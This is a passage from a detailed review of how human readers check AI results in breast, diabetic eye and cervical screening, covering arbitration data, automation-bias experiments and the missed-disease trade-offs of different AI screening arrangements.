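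Overdiagnosis makes it harder to say how much the lost cancers matter. The 28 interval cancers are the most worrying, because they were diagnosed outside screening, usually after the woman had noticed something. The 52 next-round cancers were found at screening three years later. Earlier diagnosis would have allowed simpler treatment for some of these women, but for others the delay may have made no difference, and a few may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

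Other trials suggest that the cancers only AI flags are often less dangerous. In ScreenTrustCAD, 11 of the 19 additional cancers were invasive. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI alone flagged nine invasive cancers, all of a slow-growing type. Of the 13 cancers it missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. These numbers are small, but they give programmes a reason to record the type and size of the cancers that arbitrators discard, as well as the number.

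### Reviewing AI flags after people have cleared the woman

In GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation of 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 (12%) whom the ordinary process had cleared. Two or three senior readers reviewed each case and were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so the AI's flag gave arbitrators a chance to correct an earlier mistake.

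de Vries and colleagues timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Time taken | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63%) | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A review of less than 30 seconds can still be careful, because an experienced reader can recognise a calcified blood vessel in moments. Three of the 11 cancers came from these short reviews. Longer reviews led to recall more often, probably because doubtful images take longer to judge. The most common reason for clearing a woman was that nothing had changed since her earlier mammogram (54%), followed by benign features in the marked area (30%).

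De Vries and colleagues conclude that the senior readers were "willing and able to critically assess and quickly override the AI opinion". The times show that they were willing, but the study did not show whether they were able, because it did not yet have the interval-cancer data needed to tell how many of the 1,290 women they cleared had cancer.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a similar arrangement, which four screening sites in Hungary introduced in stages. During the extended pilot, three senior radiologists each reviewed every AI flag, and one of them made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. In routine use, from July 2022, one radiologist reviewed each flag and decided alone. The sites raised the AI's threshold before routine use, which reduced flags from 11.2% of women to 7.4%.

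The number of additional cancers detected fell from 1.4 per 1,000 women in the pilot to 0.7 in routine use. The higher threshold, the loss of two reviewers or chance could each explain this drop. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, so the results don't cover the cancers that reviewers dismissed. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company that made the AI.

The next table compares how arbitrators in four countries treated AI flags that people had not acted on. In Stockholm and Germany, neither radiologist had flagged the women. In Scotland and Hungary, one reader had flagged some of the women, who were then cleared at arbitration.

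| Programme | AI flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancers | Positive predictive value | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| Germany, third reader | 861 | 17.3% | 10 | 7% | 1.2 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 4.1% | 11 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 2.1% | 13 | 59% | 1.3 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 4.0% | 11 | 23% | 0.9 |

The predictive value ranges from 7% to 59%, but the number of cancers per 100 flags hardly varies. German arbitrators recalled almost four times the share of these women that Stockholm arbitrators did, but found about as many cancers per flag. This supports the explanation that Stockholm's predictive value is high because its arbitrators were strict, not because they dismissed many cancers. The comparison is rough because the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds, and each found fewer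 than 20 of these cancers.

It also suggests that recalling more of these women would not have confirmed many more cancers at the time. This is compatible with the London results, because most of the cancers discarded there were found only later, and further tests at the original screen might have missed some of them.

A programme that reviews AI flags this way should expect about 99 in 100 to lead to no cancer diagnosis. Reviewers who dismiss almost every flag will nearly always be right, which makes it hard for them to learn from experience which flags should lead to a recall. Telling them about cancers that later appear in women they cleared would help, but that information takes years to arrive.

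### How much arbitration AI adds

Replacing a reader with AI saves one reading per woman but usually sends more women to arbitration, as the next table shows.

| Programme and role of AI | Arbitrations per 1,000 women without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| London, centre that arbitrates only disagreements: AI replaces second reader | 39 | 94 |
| London, centre that arbitrates every proposed recall: AI replaces second reader | 113 | 138 |
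| Stockholm: AI replaces one reader | 74 | 89 |
| Stockholm: AI is third reader | 74 | 108 |
| Germany: AI is third reader | 91 | 147 |
| Hungary, routine use: AI flags reviewed after double reading | 33 | 108 |

How much arbitration increases depends partly on local rules. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142% because the AI and the first reader disagreed much more often than two human readers had. The other centre already arbitrated every proposed recall, so its arbitrations rose by only 22%.

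The saving in readings still outweighs the additional arbitration. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a smaller saving of about a third at both centres. Neither estimate accounts for whether suitable staff would be available. Arbitration often requires two readers at once, and services tend to give it to their most experienced staff.

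The reduction in human readings also depends on the number of arbitrators. In the main arrangement that de Vries and colleagues modelled, AI acts as the second reader for women whom both it and the first reader would clear, and AI flags receive an additional review. This would reduce human readings by 31% with one arbitrator per additional review, 25% with two and 19% with three.

Raising the AI's threshold for additional review saves work and seems to miss few cancers. In a simulation with the Hungarian data from routine use, a higher threshold cut reviews from 1,186 to 457 and still found 10 of the 11 additional cancers. In Scotland, it would have cut them from 1,345 to 896 and also found 10 of 11. Both simulations assume that reviewers would make the same decisions with a shorter list, although reviewers might take each flag more seriously if fewer were false. A service short of arbitrators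 should therefore start with the higher threshold and lower it only if follow-up shows that it is missing cancers in patients the reviewers would have recalled.

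## Testing readers with deliberately wrong AI advice

Arbitrators in Stockholm dismissed more than 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised. But in experiments, individual readers often follow AI advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong.

In these experiments, researchers either invent the wrong advice or use cases that a real AI system got wrong. To measure automation bias, they also need to know how people read the same cases without AI, because a reader who gets a case wrong after wrong advice might have got it wrong alone.

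In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

Reading alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI, the median reader found only 39%. Automation bias can explain only about 32 percentage points of the roughly 61% overlooked with the AI, because readers overlooked 29% without it.

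The comparison with reading alone matters even more for false alarms. With the AI, the median reader wrongly recalled 61% of the healthy women it had flagged, down from 79% when the same readers worked alone. The 61% by itself would suggest heavy reliance on the AI's advice, but the mammograms evidently looked suspicious to people too, and the AI may have helped readers dismiss some of what they saw. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot without AI, but only two with it. The AI had marked three places but gave them scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

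Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the cancers the AI missed, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort. The change is small compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

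All ten readers did the session without AI first, so they may have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women in the second session because they had become less willing to recall women. The eye movements are some evidence against this explanation, since they changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. The test would have been better if half the readers had started with the AI.

### The experiment with 27 radiologists

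In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious a mammogram looks and guides the next step in care. A program that the radiologists believed to be AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The suggestions for the first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

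| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience therefore reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it. Readers also followed wrong suggestions in similar experiments with chest X-rays and pathology slides, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

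The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these ratings with ratings made without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 30 points and correct advice would have raised it by 30. The 12 mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder to rate than the rest.

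A radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category and still make the right decision about the patient. For example, choosing category 5 instead of 4 is an error, but both categories normally lead to a biopsy.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also objects that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate increases the number of misled ratings, but not necessarily the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists follow, because radiologists who notice frequent errors have a reason to trust the AI less. AI misses are rare in routine screening, so readers there have more reason to trust the AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might overlook a change in its performance after a software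 update.

The lack of real patients could have the opposite effect, since radiologists may check less carefully when their mistakes can't harm anyone. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience. But a programme shouldn't expect its own readers to resist wrong advice exactly 20% or 45% of the time.

### A list in which half the women have cancer

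Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested radiologists with a commercial AI system's own mistakes rather than invented ones. The radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without the AI and then with it. The researchers also had the original screening decisions on the same mammograms, which different radiologists had made in a setting where cancer was rare. The table's figures for people are from after arbitration.

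| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody told the study radiologists how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women. Adding the AI then moved the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity closer to its own. With it, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, found 16 they had missed, and wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

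Individual readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 in the other direction. Of the 168 women, 57 had cancer. Nearly all the changes were in doubtful cases the reader had rated 3 on a five-point scale. Readers also dismissed subtle signs, such as distorted breast tissue, more readily than specks of calcium.

These results make any test in which half the cases are cancers harder to interpret. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI partly because the list had made them unusually suspicious. Some of the fall to 75% with AI may reflect a return towards their normal level of suspicion, and 75% is still well above the 61% that the original radiologists had found. As in Taib and colleagues' study, the session with AI always came second.

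### Residents who are still learning

Two studies from 2026 tested residents, who are doctors training to become radiologists. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 fictional patients. ChatGPT wrote the cases and their estimated cancer risks, and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case, so the study could compare correct and wrong advice on the same patients.

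Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For patients with cancer, these residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of residents in their fourth or fifth year barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). They also noticed the bad advice, giving the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents.

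Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect even among very experienced radiologists, so the senior residents' results don't show that two more years of training make someone immune to wrong AI advice. The senior residents had an easier task because the text already described what the images showed. A risk estimate of 20% clearly conflicts with a written description of a typical cancer. Someone searching a mammogram for a faint abnormality may never see anything that conflicts with the AI's advice.

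In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 223 breasts on real mammograms and, four weeks later, reviewed their own ratings alongside the output of a real AI system. They changed only 9.7% of the ratings, mostly for the better. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents rated 72.0% as suspicious at first and 82.3% with AI.

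The AI may have agreed with most of the residents' first ratings, so the low rate of change doesn't show that they resisted bad advice. There was also no comparison group that reviewed its ratings without AI, so it's unclear how many changes came simply from taking a second look.

### What computer-aided detection showed earlier

Researchers had found similar problems with computer-aided detection (CAD), the older marking software tested in CADET II. It produced many marks, with at least one in 64% of cases in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a study of British mammograms from 1996.

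Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how readers perform when CAD marks are wrong or missing. Twenty readers used CAD on 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The researchers chose the sets so that CAD was wrong on half of the cancers. Because the results were unexpected, they gave the same sets to 19 other readers without CAD. The readers with CAD found significantly fewer cancers, and the gap was largest for cancers that CAD had not marked correctly. The readers with CAD may have taken a missing mark as a sign that there was nothing to find, although the two groups may also have differed in skill.

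Average results can hide this kind of harm. In a British study, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and a standard analysis found no net effect on detection. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data by reader. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but fell by 14.5 points among the six who were best at it (figures cited in Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*).

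This result can still fit with that of Dratsch and colleagues, whose most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, because Povyakalo and colleagues measured the net effect of the software, including its correct marks. Strong readers would have found most of the correctly marked cancers anyway, so they can lose more than they gain from the software even if they follow wrong advice less often than weak readers do. The size of the loss is uncertain because the strongest group had only six readers.

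American clinics adopted CAD widely, and insurers paid for it, before anyone had shown that it worked in routine screening. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Roy and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues in which overall accuracy was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues also found no improvement in accuracy. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so they are better evidence that CAD had no large benefit than that it did harm.

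The software has improved a great deal since then. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers without noticeably increasing false alarms, which CAD never achieved in American practice. Pesapane also describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. This fits the older finding that weaker readers have the most to gain.

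Readers seem to have changed less than the AI software. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using modern AI detected cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but a cancer it misses is likely to be in the area readers now look at less. Better AI can therefore improve overall results even if readers are as likely as before to follow it when it is wrong.

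### Why arbitrators overrule the AI when lone readers follow it

When arbitrators dismiss an AI flag, they decide not to recall the woman. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers misled by the AI made the same decision, clearing women whose cancers it had not marked. In London, too, arbitrators often agreed with the AI when it had missed a cancer that the first reader had flagged. A general habit of clearing women unless the evidence for recall is convincing could explain all three results, and is reasonable when almost every woman is healthy. It would also explain why Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers so rarely changed a normal reading to a suspicious one.

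False alarms do sway some readers, particularly beginners. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 brain scans as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Arbitrators tend to be experienced, which may be another reason they resist false alarms.

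Timing may also matter. Lone readers in an experiment often see the AI's advice before they have formed an opinion, whereas arbitrators in Stockholm knew that two radiologists had already cleared the woman. In the laboratory study *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers overall if they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks, but they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11% compared with 6%).

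However, forming an opinion first gave little protection in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one BI-RADS category. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and in 33.9% when they saw it after making their own judgement. The second figure seems to include cases where the first judgement was already wrong. If so, radiologists abandoned more than 33.9% of their correct judgements.

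Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Readers may give up their own first opinion more easily than the recorded opinions of two colleagues. Discussing a case could also make it easier to reject the AI's advice, though none of these experiments compared lone readers with panels on the same planted errors. Distrust of software is a less convincing explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert.

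Deference and overruling can also occur at different stages of the same programme. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, readers flagged 318 cancers without AI and 295 with it, and arbitrators then dismissed 11 in each session, so the entire net loss of 23 cancers happened before arbitration. Arbitrators cannot correct the error if the first reader leaves a cancer unflagged because the AI did not mark it. A service that plants AI errors to test its readers and arbitrators should include both misses and false alarms, and follow each case from the first reading to the final decision.

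## Human graders behind AI in diabetic eye screening

In diabetic eye screening, software often reads the photographs first, and people grade only those it flags or cannot read, so they never see the cases it misses.

### Grades, graders and unreadable photographs

The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for the body that advises British ministers on screening, describes how English graders work. They give each eye one grade for retinopathy and one for maculopathy, which is damage near the centre of the retina:

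- **R0:** no visible retinopathy.
- **R1:** tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which may leak a little but usually leave sight unaffected.
- **R2:** more widespread damage and bleeding.
- **R3:** fragile new vessels that can bleed and detach the retina.
- **M0 or M1:** maculopathy absent or present.

Referable disease means R2, R3 or M1. Patients without it return for screening in a year, or in two years after two such results in a row. If software misses the same disease at two screenings in a row, the patient waits two years for the next screening instead of one.

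The first grader reads every patient's photographs. A second grader reads the photographs that show signs of R1, R2 or M1, plus a random 10% of those the first grader called clear, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. Photographs that show R3 or can't be graded go straight to a grader who confirms referrals. Patients whose photographs can't be graded are examined with a slit lamp, a type of microscope for looking at the eye.

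Even without AI, about nine in ten of the photographs graded as clear are seen by only one person. Replacing the first grader with software is therefore a smaller change than removing one of the two readers of a mammogram, because most of that grader's clear results already went unchecked.

### Which errors each arrangement leaves unchecked

| Arrangement | Examples | AI misses | AI false alarms |
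|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone whom to refer | Clinics in California, diabetes clinics in southern India | Nobody checks them | The eye clinic corrects them after the patient has made the trip |
| AI clears some patients and people grade the rest | Scotland, the proposal for England | Nobody checks them, apart from any quality sample | Graders can correct them before referral |
| People review every AI result | Navarre, Spain | A grader can correct them | A grader can correct them |

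Letting the AI decide alone gives faster results. At seven clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, specialists read only the photographs that the software could not grade. The UK National Screening Committee review reports that 35.5% of patients flagged by the AI attended the university eye clinic within 90 days. When specialists had read all the photographs and results took up to a week, attendance was 12.0%.

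The pandemic or other changes at the clinics could explain part of this difference. But during the period when the AI group was screened, attendance was also low (11.7%) among patients whose photographs a specialist had to read later. A human check that delays the result may therefore cause some patients to miss treatment, even if it makes the result more accurate.

The Californian figures are weak evidence of how much disease the AI missed. It flagged 21 of 22 patients with referable disease, but this counts only people who later had an eye examination. Of 1,222 patients, 1,042 had no such examination, mostly because the AI had cleared them. This verification bias also distorts catch rates in mammography.

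### Scotland's graders correct false alarms but not misses

Scotland started its national programme in 2003, according to *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015). *Design, recruitment, and baseline characteristics of the LENS trial* explains that software now usually does the first of three levels of grading. The software, iGradingM, passes on photographs that show any retinopathy or are ungradable. Junior graders then look for disease that might threaten sight, and senior graders decide who needs a specialist.

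The UK National Screening Committee review summarises a 2024 study by Fleming and colleagues that makes it possible to separate the software's work from the human graders'. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists provided the correct answers for 743 images, many of them difficult.

| | Flagged among 583 diseased or ungradable images | Flagged among 160 healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 542 | 61 |
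| Software followed by human graders | 541 | 16 |

The graders removed 45 of the software's 61 false alarms (74%) and wrongly dismissed only one correct finding. They caught none of its 41 misses because they never saw those images. Many of the 41 may have shown only mild retinopathy, which would not have led to a referral.

In a quality exercise, Scottish graders read the same images without the software and found 95.8% of the diseased or ungradable ones, compared with 92.8% for software and people together. Their specificity was lower, 75.3% compared with 90.0%. People may be more suspicious in an exercise than in daily work, so the difference does not show that Scotland would find more disease without its software.

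Scotland checks its software the same way it checks its staff. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* describes continuous internal checks of the automated results and an external exercise twice a year. Newer software could reduce the graders' work further. Retinal Physician, a professional magazine, reports that a deep-learning system tested on 11 years of Scottish screening would leave people about 44% of cases to grade, with a sensitivity of 96.6% for visible disease. It also reports that Singapore uses the SELENA+ system nationally to sort patients before human grading, and that this saved 20% of screening costs in an economic model.

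### When people review every result

The screening programme at the University Hospital of Navarre kept its human graders when it introduced AI in July 2020. Four specially trained general practitioners (GPs) see the AI's proposal and then assess the photographs. An ophthalmologist reviews the patients they refer and decides who needs an eye examination.

The GPs differed widely in how often they agreed with the AI's proposed referrals, according to the UK National Screening Committee review. One agreed 87% of the time and another only 23%. When the AI proposed no referral, they agreed in 94.6% to 99.9% of cases. Most of these patients really were healthy, so the high agreement doesn't prove that the GPs deferred to the AI.

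The GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients to the ophthalmologist than before, but the share of all screened patients called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. These figures imply that the ophthalmologist called in about 1.7 times as large a share of the GPs' referrals. The AI may have helped the GPs better choose which patients to refer, but there was no comparison group, and disease may have become more common after the disruption of the pandemic.

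The results also do not show whether the GP who rejected 77% of the AI's referrals was right, because the ophthalmologist did not see those patients. A programme with such large differences between graders should send a sample of rejected AI referrals to an ophthalmologist.

In Baek and colleagues' study, human specialists looking at every photograph would have corrected only about half of the AI's misses of diabetic retinopathy.

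### Eight commercial systems on London photographs

If nobody reviews the patients whom AI clears, detecting disease in those patients depends on the software's sensitivity, which differs widely between products. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight systems on 201,438 screenings from north-east London. Of the 25 manufacturers invited, those that declined may have expected poor results.

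The systems flagged between 83.7% and 98.7% of referable disease, and the more sensitive ones generally left more screenings for people to grade. MONA found 84.2% of referable disease and would have left 23% of screenings for people to grade. NEC's system found 98.7% and would have left 74%, while EyeArt found 98.2% and would have left 48%.

Rudnicka and colleagues report that all eight systems did at least as well as human first graders on R2 and R3. But the comparison favours the software, because the AI got credit for flagging any abnormality or failing to read the image, while first graders got credit only if they called the disease referable. In practice, a first grader who notices any retinopathy passes the photographs on.

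First graders noticed some retinopathy in 99.4% of R2 cases and 98.4% of R3 cases. Only two AI systems, EyeArt and NEC's, matched them at both grades. The human figures are probably too high because 90% of the photographs that first graders called clear never got a second reading.

Software can also clear a photograph that is too poor to judge, an error that overall sensitivity does not show. The published percentages imply that MONA cleared about 3,600 of the 5,622 screenings that human graders had called ungradable, compared with about 200 for EyeArt. If nobody reviews cleared photographs, a patient whose cataract hides the retina could receive a normal result. A service should therefore test its software on unreadable photographs as well as diseased ones.

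Rejecting too many photographs is also a problem, because each rejection leads to another test or a referral. In a German study included in the UK National Screening Committee review, staff took photographs without dilating the pupils. Software could not analyse 27% of patients' images and ophthalmologists could not analyse 25%, so better software alone would have helped little.

Results from one screening programme may not hold in another. Scotland takes one photograph of each eye and England takes two with dilated pupils, so *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* retested automated grading on English-style images. Conditions differed more in India, where field workers took photographs with a handheld camera during house-to-house visits. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* found that software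 developed on images of dilated eyes correctly labelled only 62.7% of referable disease in these photographs. The software may have rejected some of the remaining cases as ungradable, which would still have brought them to someone's attention.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared Google's software with local graders on 25,326 existing images from Thailand's national programme. The software found 97% of referable retinopathy and the graders found 74%, though the software's specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%). In such a programme, AI working alone would miss far less disease than graders working alone. A later Thai study followed 7,651 patients through live screening and found a sensitivity of 91.4%, but this was for sight-threatening disease rather than referable retinopathy.

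### How many cases go unseen

Suppose a service screens 100,000 people with the same mix of disease as in north-east London, and human graders review only what the AI flags. The number of cases they never see at each grade is the total number of cases at that grade multiplied by one minus the AI's sensitivity for it. With MONA, for example, they would miss about 31 of the 982 R3 cases (982 × (1 − 0.968)).

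| | Cases | Unseen with EyeArt | Unseen with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | 982 | 6 | 31 |
| R2 | 1,927 | 4 | 31 |
| R1 with maculopathy | 9,244 | 203 | 1,858 |
| All referable disease | 12,153 | 213 | 1,920 |
| Screenings that people grade | | 48,500 | 22,800 |

Choosing EyeArt over MONA would give people another 25,700 screenings to grade. They would find one additional case of referable disease for every 15 extra screenings, but only one additional R2 or R3 case for about every 500. Whether the extra grading is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a case of mild maculopathy.

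A missed case often does little harm. Some M1 cases need no treatment yet, and most of the patients whom the AI missed in London had been photographed again within months. Among 18,887 screenings with referable disease and good vision, each of the eight systems missed between 5 and 24 patients whom the programme had referred urgently, and between 6 and 56 other hospital referrals for retinopathy.

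The counts in the table are probably too low, because they leave out disease that both the AI and the human graders missed.

### Re-reading what the AI has cleared

The proposal for England would have people re-read a random 10% of the screenings that the AI clears. In the example with EyeArt, this would add 5,150 readings, including about 21 of the 213 unseen cases of referable disease and about one of the ten R2 and R3 cases.

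A sample of this size is useful for monitoring the AI, but most patients whose disease the AI missed would still receive a normal result. The sample also cannot track the most serious misses at a single service, because one case a year could easily become two by chance. A doubling of all referable misses, from about 21 to 43, would be noticeable. Services should watch that total for early warning and combine their R2 and R3 results.

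A service would find more misses if it chose its sample by risk. MONA detected 90% of referable disease in people under 30 but only 76% in those aged 75 or over, so a service using MONA could re-read a larger share of older patients' photographs. It would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall miss rate.

Poor eyesight is also useful for deciding which patients' images need human grading. When Rudnicka and colleagues also sent every patient with vision of 6/12 or worse to human graders, sensitivity for referable disease rose to between 87% and 99%, depending on the system. The share of screenings that needed human grading, at its lowest for any system, rose from 23% to 35%, so the rule cancels part of the reduction in graders' work.

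The largest published check of this kind comes from India, where Google's software has screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter, including some that the AI had cleared. Three American ophthalmologists then re-graded each of the 4,537 sampled photographs.

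Re-grading works better for eye photographs than for mammograms, because retinopathy grades describe what is visible in the photograph, whereas some cancers do not show up on a mammogram. A panel can therefore measure how often the AI misses disease without waiting years for follow-up. The panel's grades are less reliable for swelling of the macula, which is harder to see in a photograph than in a three-dimensional scan.

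The software referred all 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy. It underestimated the severity in four of them but still graded it high enough for a referral. It missed 3.7% of sight-threatening disease when the definition also included macular swelling.

Zero misses among 146 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. At that miss rate, it would have missed more than 500 others. The study also left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and these were probably harder for the AI. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, which developed the system with the Indian hospitals.

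Re-grading also showed that the software rejected usable photographs. It called 20.9% of photographs ungradable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. It rejected about a third of the photographs from patients over 60. The programme refers patients whose photographs are ungradable, so local graders could spare some of them a trip by checking the rejected photographs first.

The programme used the software at its vision centres, where an ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely, and at the diabetes clinics, where patients only had photographs taken and graded by the AI. Comparing missed cases between these sites could help show what the ophthalmologists' review adds, if the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

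### The British decision

In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading in the diabetic eye programme (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026), although Scotland was already using it. The committee invited comments until 3 August on a new evidence review, which concludes that some systems are good enough to test in working NHS services. The committee planned to update its recommendation after considering the responses.

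The review found no British study since 2020 on whether automated grading is cost-effective. It also found no study that replaced the first grader with AI, kept human second and arbitration graders, and compared the final grades with those of an all-human service. Evidence on how second graders react to additional AI referrals is limited, so the reviewers want any NHS test to measure this. They also suggest re-reading more than 10% of cleared screenings, at least at first.

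They propose two designs for the test. AI could replace the first grader and send the screenings it flags straight to second graders, or it could filter screenings so that first graders read only those it flags. The choice matters most when the system is sensitive but raises many false alarms. Judging by the final grades, second graders in north-east London now read about 37 of every 100 screenings. If EyeArt replaced the first grader, they would read about 54, including the 10% sample.

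Using the AI as a filter saves less work, but first graders could remove many false alarms before they reached more experienced staff. It also keeps first graders in practice, and a service will need to recruit its future second graders from among them. Neither design gives people a better chance of catching a miss, so an NHS test should begin by checking a large sample of cleared screenings and reduce the sample only when the results justify it.

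## Human review behind AI in pathology and cervical smear reading

Cervical smear readers may see only the parts of a slide that a machine has selected, just as some graders never see the eye photographs that AI has cleared. Laboratories used this method before modern AI, and a large randomised trial showed how much disease it misses.

A cervical smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. One slide holds roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 cells (Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography*). Traditionally, a cytoscreener, a laboratory worker trained to read smears, searches the whole slide under a microscope, mostly for signs of tissue changes that could become cancer. Pathologists grade these changes on a later biopsy as CIN1, CIN2 or CIN3, and doctors usually treat CIN2 or worse.

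### How machines select fields and clear slides

A field-selecting device scans the slide and picks out the fields of view where cells look most abnormal. An automated microscope then shows each field to the cytoscreener. If all the fields look normal, the cytoscreener can report the smear as negative without seeing the rest of the slide. If something looks suspicious, they search the whole slide. Some devices also rank the slides and mark the least suspicious for "no further review", so that a laboratory can report them without anyone examining them.

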